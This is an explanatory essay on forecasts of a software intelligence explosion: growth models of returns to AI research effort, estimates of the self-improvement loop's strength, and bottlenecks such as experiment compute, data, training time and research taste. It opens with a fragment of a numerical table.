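| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

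Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts after reading the assessment, using the 1.7 figure. In September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) had taken a skeptical view of self-improvement, and the smaller values in the table are also consistent with that view.

The effect of better training methods is harder to separate from AI's help than the effect of chips is. A new form of reinforcement learning could raise the pace for a year or two, as the 2024 acceleration did, whether people or AI systems invented it. Benchmark tuning is also a problem. Most of the tests in the AECI are internal, so other companies cannot train their models to pass them, but Anthropic's researchers tend to work on what those tests measure. If they got better at that, the AECI would rise faster than the models' usefulness on other work.

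All of METR's published ratios are above 1, so Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks probably did rise faster after October 2025. The internal models make it unlikely that a single jump at Mythos explains the whole change. But one year of scores cannot show whether AI labor, experiment chips, new hires or a better training method was the cause, because any of them would make scores rise faster. Separating these causes would require figures for each stage of training and for the growth in staff and experiment compute over the same months. METR saw some of those figures, but they are not public.

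## Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

If AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, the company gets better models sooner, and those models can speed up the next round of research. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, or the speed-up could fade. Better models add research labor, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

Most of the debate is about a software intelligence explosion, in which algorithms and data improve while the number of chips stays the same. Companies would probably keep buying chips, but forecasters leave that growth out to see whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

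### A toy model

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to illustrate the problem. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

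If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 75% as long as the one before, the times add up to 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months, by which point the software would be infinitely efficient.

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. Progress accelerates in the second because the workforce doubles each time, while the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

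### The growth model

The equation behind most of these forecasts comes from the economics of innovation:

dS/dt = k · E^λ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, E is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures the penalty for working in parallel, since ten researchers who duplicate each other's work achieve less than ten times as much as one.

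The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, AI systems supply the effort, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. E then rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate of software is:

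(dS/dt)/S = constant · S^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and falls if r is below 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share that effort, so with no penalty for parallel work, the time needed is multiplied by 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1). If this factor, q, is below 1 and the first doubling takes time T, all the doublings together take T/(1 − q). The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

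| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years | No limit |

Real software cannot double infinitely many times. No program will let a pocket calculator match a top human expert, so any given set of chips must have some best possible software. As researchers approach that limit, r must fall to zero. The finite totals in the table are therefore upper limits on how long the formula can keep working.

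Progress that slows over time can still be fast at first. With r at 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes the software about thirty times as efficient in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this pace is roughly as fast as frontier AI was already improving from software, chips and spending combined.

A penalty for parallel work changes the factor to 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). For the same r, this makes acceleration or slowdown more gradual but does not turn one into the other. If λ is 0.3 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, instead of 89% without the penalty. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a heavy penalty, with more waste and repetition as companies put more agents on a problem.

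### Estimating r

Forecasters can estimate r before AI automates research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. The best data available to Eth and Davidson came from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI estimated r for that field at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its preliminary work on language models suggested a value at least as high.

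| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is very rough. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year, while the number of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7%, which gives a ratio of 4. But most programmers never design a new algorithm, so job and degree counts may be a poor measure of research effort.

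Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to a range of about 1 to 4 because training efficiency leaves out gains from post-training and from models becoming more capable. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in all these fields had a growing supply of computing power, which a software intelligence explosion by definition would not have.

In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden make these adjustments one at a time.

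| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work only at larger scales | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. For the fifth row, Davidson and Houlden compare two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16 to correct for this. Other steps, such as the increase for post-training, are closer to guesses.

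The adjustment for more capable models can by itself determine whether r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would have made r almost exactly 1, and a factor of 2.5 would have made it about 1.5.

They allow for such errors by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives a 58% chance that r is above 1, which is why they say progress will probably accelerate after full automation.

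### What happens after full automation

Davidson and Houlden then simulate progress from the day AI can do all AI research, which they define as the point when a company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that software had been doubling every three months and supplying half of all progress, and that the number of chips no longer grows.

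| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent for parallel work | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The third input is the least certain. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first such AI will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then allow for AI to learn more efficiently than the brain does, for instance from better-chosen data.

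The simulation repeatedly doubles the software, changes the doubling time by the formula above and lowers r by a fixed amount. The reduction is just large enough for r to reach zero at the limit of what software can do. Running it many times with different inputs gives these probabilities:

| Progress, measured at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
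| More than 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress at that rate would increase effective compute about a thousandfold. Davidson and Houlden compare this to the change from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from the first ChatGPT to o3.

Most of this speed comes from the initial jump, and feedback adds much less. At the median, software improves eight times as fast from the first day. Since software supplies half of progress, that gives four years of progress in one year even if the pace never rises again. If every run kept its initial pace, about 60% would pass three years of progress and about 17% would pass ten, which is almost the same as the published results.

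With the median inputs, r falls from 1.2 to 1 when progress is a sixth of the way to the limit, which amounts to less than two years' worth of progress. By then, feedback has raised the pace by at most about a third, and progress begins to slow. A long acceleration requires a much higher r, a much more distant limit, or both.

A critic of these results should therefore look first at the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden calculate it partly by assuming that labor can replace experiment compute about as well as the Cobb-Douglas formula implies, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates fall on both sides of that assumption. Weaker AI systems will also find many of the easier improvements before full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden tested this by letting the speed-up build over five years, with a higher starting r and more room for improvement because the simulation then begins earlier.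 The chance of three years' progress in one year stayed at about 60%, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 30%.

### How short each round can get

These models treat improvement as continuous, but in practice a company has to design, train and test each new system before that system can help build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time. He shows that progress can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit before that date, so the generation time has to shrink toward zero quickly enough.

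He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years.

If the rounds instead took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit, so progress would not become infinite by any date, however large the gain from each round. If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, even a small fixed gain per round would make progress infinite within that time.

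Ord doubts that companies can shorten the generation time indefinitely. He thinks growth would probably speed up while automation shortens each generation, then settle into a faster but steady exponential, and finally level off near some limit.

This rules out infinite progress, but growth could still be extremely fast. If the shortest possible round took a month and doubled effective compute, a year of such rounds would increase it 4,096-fold, compared with about tenfold a year recently. The difference between that and a mathematical singularity would hardly reassure anyone worried about the effects of an intelligence explosion.

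Ord's distinction is more useful for interpreting data. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would stay finite on every future date, though the pattern may look like the approach to a singularity. The choice of measure can also be misleading. A model's time horizon could become infinite just because the model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses, even if it still could not do other things that people can.

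### How strong the loop is today

Forethought's estimates describe AI research after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's current contribution is enough to keep progress accelerating. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people disagree about what it means. Two of them report in a note for METR that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research done without people.

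They look instead for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which better AI would speed up progress even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. In simplified form, their condition is:

r × u × c > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort that a company gets from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The group estimates from Epoch AI's data that c is about 6.5. It sets r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if u is above 0.15.

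Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

For a rough estimate of u, the group compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. If AI gave researchers no uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift at the end, productivity rose by about 9% per point. That makes the strength of the loop about 0.56, a little over half of what the speed-up would need to feed on itself. The true value was probably lower, because the group thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high and labor is only part of research effort.

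The blogger and novelist Ramez Naam went further in September 2026, citing this model to argue that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very fast compared with nearly any other technology, but he thinks progress is getting harder and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace.

The figures from Cunningham's group imply a gap of only 1.8, so Naam's range requires less favorable inputs, such as those in the table. The labor weight is the share of the uplift, on a logarithmic scale, that carries over into research effort.

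| Labor uplift gained over the 16 points | Weight of labor | Times stronger the loop must be, if r is 1 | If r is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.8 | Already strong enough |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 10.7 | 5.1 |

If r is 1, Naam's range fits an uplift of 2 to 4 and a labor weight of a third. Those values are reasonable, since researchers' salaries also made up a third of training costs in one of the group's sources. But an r of 1 comes from a study of pre-training alone, which found that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. The highest estimate the group cites for all of a model's training is tenfold growth a year, which would make r about 2.1 and every gap half as large.

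r may be lower than 2.1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have more than tripled over the past year. If it did, some of the faster progress came from greater effort.

A larger problem for Naam is that the calculation averages over a period when AI went from barely helping researchers to helping them a great deal. If uplift rose from 2 to 4 over the last four of the 16 points, it grew by about 19% per point during that stretch. With a labor weight of one half, research effort then grew by about 9% per point, twice the average over all 16 points at the same weight. Cunningham's group says u is probably rising and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In the METR note, the group calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

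Full automation would also strengthen the loop. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth quadrupling the number of AI researchers, because the researchers also become more capable. If AI supplied all research labor and labor had a weight of one half, doubling efficiency would double research effort. With r at 1, the loop would have a strength of 1. Even if Naam is right about the loop in September 2026, automation alone could close most of the gap he describes.

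### Cotra's extrapolation

About six weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Naam wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Cotra drew a very different conclusion from that assessment, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Suppose Anthropic now progresses twice as fast as it used to, and its pace doubles again each time it makes what used to be a year's progress. The next year's worth would take six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. With that much compounding, the company would reach superintelligence within a year, however much progress it requires, because the intervals never add up to more than a year.

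If the pace doubles only with every two years' worth of progress, the same sum comes to two years. The past year fits this slower assumption better, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while it made about two years' worth of progress. But one doubling doesn't prove that another will follow, and even the slower assumption may overstate the compounding due to AI, because METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began.

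Cotra's own argument about diminishing returns provides a test of the extrapolation. In the earlier example of a company whose staff and chips triple each year, uplift had to grow ninefold a year just to keep software progress at twice its old speed. For progress to keep speeding up, uplift has to grow even faster.

Anthropic's research staff reported a median uplift of about 4 in March 2026, and staff informally reported about 12 by early November. If both figures are right, uplift has been growing about sixfold a year, which is too slow to maintain the new pace, let alone double it again. If the true uplift in March was only 2, it has been growing about 18-fold a year, and the acceleration should continue. Anthropic thought the March figure was somewhat too high, and the two figures did not come from the same survey, so the evidence is consistent with either outcome.

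Better measurements would settle this question sooner than more theory. Companies could estimate how much research effort each new model adds, as Cunningham's group suggests, by randomly giving some researchers the new model and others the old one. No researcher would have to work without AI, the condition that drove many developers away from METR's trial.

### A runaway or a spurt

A loop that is strong enough to feed on itself may not stay that way. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then slows, because only people can pick the apples that remain.

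Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. If training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient, even an infinite improvement in that step would at most double overall efficiency. Some kinds of improvement also have a low limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed.

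They expect AI to help most where it can easily check its results, such as when making a model cheaper to run. New network designs are harder to test. An acceleration could also remain narrow, because the loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but not at law or managing people. The group considers a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that helps with everything else.

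In its early months, a growth spurt would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion, with benchmark scores rising faster and researchers reporting larger gains. The two should differ in which parts of the research speed up. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training at Anthropic. Until it can, people still have to make the harder advances, and Anthropic's current acceleration could be a growth spurt.

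## What could hold the loop back

AI systems able to make the hardest advances in training would still need chips to test their ideas, and data and time for training. The growth formula leaves these out. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to estimates from three fields of AI research. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today within a year and a half of full automation, assuming no other bottleneck slows it. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks an explosion is possible but describes the evidence on most bottlenecks as mixed, indirect or missing.

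### A million researchers sharing the same chips

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill imagine a million AI systems, each better than the best human researcher. They report that experts disagree widely about how much faster AI would then progress.

A million may be too low. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

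If a company used AI to go from 2,000 researchers to 20 million but kept the same chips for experiments, each researcher would have one ten-thousandth as much chip capacity as before. Running the AI researchers would also take chips from customers or from the experiments.

Forethought suggests several ways around the compute shortage. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and if a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on prompts, fine-tuning and the tools around a model, which need less compute.

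More efficient algorithms may not allow more experiments if experiments have to grow along with the final model. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments, each 1% of the size of its final training run. If its algorithms become ten times as efficient, it can run 1,000 experiments of the old size. But if it also uses the new algorithms to train a final model that is effectively ten times larger, and each experiment must still be 1% of that size, it can again run only 100.

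Avoiding bugs and wasted runs helps with experiments of any size, but the gain is limited. If half of today's experiments are wasted, removing all the waste can at most double the number of useful ones. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how well small experiments predict large ones, which is also why the formal estimates of substitution between labor and compute conflict. Chan and colleagues say that settling the question will take more data.

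### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are misleading when an algorithm helps a small model only a little but a large one a great deal. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, a Forethought podcast episode from November 2026, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss what this would mean for AI researchers with small experiment budgets.

The transformer is one such algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared it with the LSTM, the older network design that it replaced in language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the results:

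| Training compute, in operations | Compute multiplier from using a transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 28 |
| The amount used for the first transformer, in 2017 | 91 (extrapolated) |

The transformer looked promising in small experiments, but some other advances help mainly at larger scale. The Chinchilla rule, a better way to divide compute between model size and training text, had almost no advantage over the previous rule at 10²⁰ operations, but it gives at least a tenfold gain at frontier scale. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, also helps more as compute grows. One study estimates its gain at sevenfold and another at twentyfold, and they disagree about how quickly the gain rises.

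Because of algorithms like these, past software progress may have depended less on new ideas than it seemed to. *On the Origin* estimates that algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency every 7 months, as training runs grew. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of it would have come from the transformer.

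Davidson writes that an effect of this size would halve r, the returns to research effort, and "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. But his median estimate of r, 1.2, already includes a similar reduction. He and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16, or 0.56, based on image recognition, and the language-model figures give 7/13, or 0.54. The agreement supports their adjustment and means that subtracting the effect again would count it twice. However, r would be much lower if the coming years brought nothing as important as the transformer.

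*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago project that tested several algorithms on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale gave a combined multiplier of about 3.5, while the transformer gives a multiplier of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to algorithms that need a lot of compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

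Davidson objects that algorithmic progress did not slow as frontier-scale runs became rarer. Josephson replies that an experiment a leading company calls small may now use hundreds of its best chips, which is enough to reveal many of these algorithms.

Automated researchers at such a company would have those chips too. If the company could afford ten training runs of 10²⁷ operations a year and divided that compute among a million AI researchers, each would get 10²² operations a year. That is enough to discover the transformer and probably the Chinchilla rule. To test ideas that help only above 10²⁵ operations, the researchers would have to pool their shares, and they could try only about a thousand such ideas a year.

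Scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Forethought points out that each increase in compute may make new algorithms worth using, so a company that automated research when it had far more chips than companies have today might have many such algorithms left to discover. Good ideas are also easier to recognize at scale, where even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. But all these measurements concern pre-training. Reinforcement learning appears to work poorly on small models, but nobody has measured how its gains grow with compute.

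### Waiting for models to train

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If every round of improvement required a new run of that length, a company could complete at most four rounds a year, however fast its researchers worked.

Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In its example, runs take two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The company uses a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. If it did this every time, the runs would take 60 days, 20 days, 7 days and so on, for a total of 90 days.

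But researchers would need to find another 30-fold gain for every run. If pre-training algorithms improve threefold a year, a common estimate, a 30-fold gain takes about three years. Even if full automation made research eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median estimate, the gain would take between four and five months. Early in an explosion, finding new ideas could therefore take longer than training.

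Companies also choose how long to train each model. A longer run can produce a better model from the same chips, but during an explosion that model might be out of date before it was finished, so companies would prefer shorter runs. They could also keep improving one model through post-training. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far these methods can go, and Ord expects the time for each round to reach some minimum.

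### Whether the data will run out

Internet text may become scarce before research is fully automated. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. How much this would limit an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much past progress came from better data.

Patel and Han tried to measure this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public dataset and a public model-building recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing how well they predicted text would have been unfair when they were trained on different text.

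| What improved between 2019 and 2025 | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 |
| Model design and training recipe | 3.7 |
| Both together | About 15 |

The two gains partly overlap, since multiplying them would give 44. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were using scrapes of the whole internet and training classifiers to select the documents that would most improve a model.

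Patel takes this as a sign that AI could do the work. Ryan Greenblatt adds that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by training models on different data and comparing the results.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data and a few scale-dependent algorithms may explain most of the measured gains. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar case, but reports signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more.

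Patel and Han's experiments were very small, however. The largest used 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3's training. A small model can store little, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Many advances in model design are also meant to stop very large training runs from failing, and small experiments cannot show their value.

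The results are also weak evidence about the future supply of data. Most of the datasets were selected from the same scrape of the web, and the gains from filtering it are limited. Companies could generate synthetic text instead. Patel has said elsewhere that better synthetic data was one of the main improvements, but he and Han did not test methods for producing it.

### Why Davidson expects data to slow an explosion but not stop it

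In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues that the amount of data doesn't need to grow, because software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in each experiment.

He considers data quality a more serious obstacle. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI surpasses the experts, it can no longer improve by learning from their demonstrations, so it will have to produce its own examples, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, which takes compute.

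AI systems that do research may also have trouble understanding the methods they invent. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, but no such literature will exist for a method an AI has just discovered. Models still need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so they could fall behind human researchers on new methods even if they match them on existing ones.

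Davidson expects both problems to slow every step of an explosion by about the same proportion. If each step took 50% longer, for example, steps of 4, 3 and 2.25 months would become 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months. Progress would still accelerate, and he would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the delay stays proportional. If the first step still took 4 months but good data became 50% harder to produce with each step, the same three steps would take 4, 4.5 and 5.1 months, and progress would slow. Davidson notes that data in many areas has already come close to the level of human experts. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small, but he calls this only plausible.

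Nathan Lambert, who helped train the open model Tülu 3, raises a more practical objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. His team found that a small synthetic dataset meant to teach instruction-following also made the model better at mathematics and reasoning. He considers this a lucky find because the team could not have reached it by steadily raising a score. Automated researchers could try many more datasets and so make more such finds, but they would have to test each dataset on many skills to notice them.

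Davidson is less confident about the years before full automation. Companies have plenty of data on coding but little that demonstrates good research taste. If reinforcement learning continues to generalize poorly, they may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job. Forethought says this could delay automation significantly.

### Choosing the right experiment

Research taste matters more when chips are scarce. If a million AI researchers could test only a thousand ideas at large scale each year, progress would depend heavily on which ideas they chose.

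AI is improving at some of these choices. In Anthropic's test on moments when a researcher had chosen badly, a newer Claude model did better. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work. An automated system has also come up with ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, although workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

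These tests mostly involve judging a specific suggestion or producing a modest result. None shows that AI can decide which expensive project a company should attempt next. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Even a small share of work left to people can limit the speed of the whole process. If people must do 10% of the research at their usual speed, infinitely fast AI can make research at most ten times as fast overall. Reducing their share to 5% raises the limit to twenty times.

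*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve for an intelligence explosion to continue on a fixed supply of chips. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back progress, and if AI only takes over more tasks, a company has to spread the same chips across all of them. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such limits, but they know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult.

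### Lambert's case for a slower loop

Lambert combined several of these bottlenecks in an April 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI eventually makes research at least 100 times as fast. He argued that AI would become very good at improving a single score, while major advances depend on intuition gained from handling data and on large bets, such as the decision to train GPT-3. AlphaGo far surpassed people at the board game Go, he said, because it dealt only with the game, while AI research has no such clear boundaries or rules.

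In his 2026 follow-up for Interconnects, Lambert adds that a researcher can get a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI systems to have the same problem when they direct other agents. Leaders will also keep rationing compute, and he doubts they would give AI billions of dollars' worth of chips for its own experiments. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

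One commenter on the 2025 article, who thinks a software intelligence explosion is likely, replied that *AI 2027* already assumes much of this. In its scenario, automating all the engineering makes research only about five times as fast, and the commenter expects closer to three. The scenario's larger speed-ups come after AI surpasses people at the whole job, including the messy work with data. So the disagreement is largely about how long AI will take to go from excellent coder to excellent researcher. The scenario puts that step at about five years of human work without AI's help, and the commenter thought three to ten years was reasonable.

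The commenter also doubted that companies would deny chips to AI researchers who were making rapid progress, because better algorithms would pay for the research by cutting the cost of serving customers. Lambert answered that the large gains in research speed come from compute rather than ability.

Events since then have weakened part of Lambert's case. He expected no obvious acceleration and pointed to AI's failure to make discoveries, but METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and AI has settled major open questions in mathematics. His argument about intuition has held up better, because AI at Anthropic still needed people for the hardest advances.

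### Which bottleneck would come first

The table ranks the bottlenecks by when those who predict each one expect it to limit progress. Where they give no date, the ranking is based on the conditions they describe.

| Bottleneck | When it would start to limit progress |
|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Already. In 2025, Lambert described all the top companies as very short of chips. |
| Research taste | Already, according to Lambert, wherever researchers have more agents than good tasks to give them. |
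| Data | Partly already, since Davidson thinks it reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs. Internet text falls further behind after 2028, and a lack of better-than-human examples matters once AI surpasses the experts. |
| Scale-dependent algorithms | When training compute stops growing, or when software research speeds up so much that new chips cannot keep pace. |
| Training time | When researchers find large improvements faster than a company can train models that use them. |

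METR sees no obvious obstacle to Anthropic accelerating further over the next year. If that is right, shortages of chips and research taste may already be slowing the company, but not enough to keep its pace from rising. A company that keeps adding chips could put off the problem of scale-dependent algorithms for years, but its progress would then depend on new hardware as well as better software.

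## From automated research to a transformed world

An AI system that got past all of these bottlenecks might still be an expert in only one field. It would have to learn other kinds of work, far surpass the experts and then change industry, science and the economy before most people would recognize a singularity. Forecasters who agree about automated AI research can disagree by decades about when these later steps would happen.

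### From AI research to other work

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to be good only at AI research, but Daniel Kokotajlo expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) to follow soon after. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel published, he argues that automated research would quickly remove the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more examples than a person does to learn something. He thinks AI could then learn flexibly from all kinds of experience.

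Patel has argued for a year and a half that this weakness limits what AI can do in ordinary jobs. He thinks it is naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. If automated researchers solve the learning problem, that one advance would open many professions to AI at once. If they do not, companies may have to build training tasks for each profession separately, as they did for coding.

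Some of those tasks will be slow to score. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can change a training method and soon see whether it helped, whereas advances in biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the physical world. They think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general.

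### From expert to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) tried to estimate the time to superintelligence. They asked how long human researchers would need for each step with a fixed supply of chips, and then how much AI would speed up that work. They placed a superintelligent AI researcher between the SAR and superintelligence. Such a system is vastly better than any person at AI research, but not necessarily at anything else. The forecast clearly shows what a short takeoff depends on, though the AI Futures Project has since replaced it.

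| Step | Time for people alone (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI, from start to end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times |

The two steps add up to 114 years of human work, yet the forecast's median date for superintelligence came only nine months after its median date for the SAR. Almost all of the difference comes from the speed-ups. If AI sped up software research by a constant factor of 25, the work would take four and a half years. At a factor of eight, Forethought's median estimate for fully automated research, it would take 14 years.

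Kokotajlo and Lifland say they relied heavily on intuition, and their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Nobody has observed a research group 25 times as productive as today's, let alone 2,000 times.

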